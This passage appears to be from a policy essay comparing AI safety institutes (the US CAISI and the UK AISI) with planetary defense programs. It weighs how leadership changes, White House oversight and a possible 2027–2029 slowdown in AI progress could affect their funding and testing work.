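A powerful ally can also take over the program it helps. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior CAISI officials will answer to Kratsios and the national cyber director. ABC News describes the center's move toward the White House as informal. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry, while others expect more prominence and perhaps more funding for the center. Both could easily happen.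 The center also has no permanent leader. One director lost the job within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months.

Asteroid advocates had some protection against this because Congress had written the 140-meter goal into law before human spaceflight needed their survey. AI safety is gaining allies before any such law exists. Obernolte's bill could offer similar protection if it gave the center its own goal as well as permanent status. For example, the bill could give the center a duty to test every major model for signs that it evades human control and to publish the results.

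### Three quiet years

AI development is not slowing down. On November 29, 2026, AISI wrote to Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, that capabilities "are advancing rapidly". The letter, quoted in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), adds that companies are using AI to build their next models and that there is evidence that this is speeding up development.

Planetary defense could prove its staying power only in years when little drew attention to asteroids. AI safety would face the same test if, from 2027 to 2029, new AI models barely improved, no serious accident happened and the news moved on.

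In a slowdown, CAISI's low cost would protect it a little, because cutting $10 million would barely change the federal budget. The center would probably keep about that much and lose 8% or 9% of its value over three years if inflation is 3%. The proposed increase to $28 million would be less secure, because it depends on a race for markets that would seem less urgent. In Britain, ministers could simply let the extra £120 million run out. But if AI companies stopped hiring, both institutes would benefit, because governments could employ excellent researchers for much less.

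If the companies' income fell, the constituency would shrink there first, because they would have little reason to keep paying people whose work doesn't sell anything. Researchers with public grants would at least fight to renew them, which gives Britain an advantage over the United States.

Testing before release would be harder to sustain if there were fewer important new models to test, because officials could say that the existing ones had passed and the job was done, as they could after DART. A target for proving software libraries safe would be easier to sustain. If programmers had proved the safety of 40% of a fixed list, the unfinished 60% could still embarrass those responsible.

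Cybersecurity work would probably survive best, and with good reason, because the danger from misuse could keep growing for a while after the public had lost interest. Criminals would keep learning to use the models that already exist. If open models kept improving while the best closed ones stood still, they could catch up within about half a year on AISI's figures. Anyone could then download a model as good at hacking as the best in the world, and a company's safeguards protect only the models it controls. Whatever slowed the closed models might slow the open ones too, so the gap might close later or never.

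Research on controlling AI systems much more capable than today's would be the most likely to lose funding. It has no obvious ally, its results are difficult to count, and three years without progress in AI would make it look unnecessary. Those years would also be an unusually good time to do the research, since a method developed in 2027 would still apply to the best models of 2029. A separate budget line, like the one for planetary defense, could protect the research's funding from competing uses, but supporters would have to secure it while AI is still in the news.
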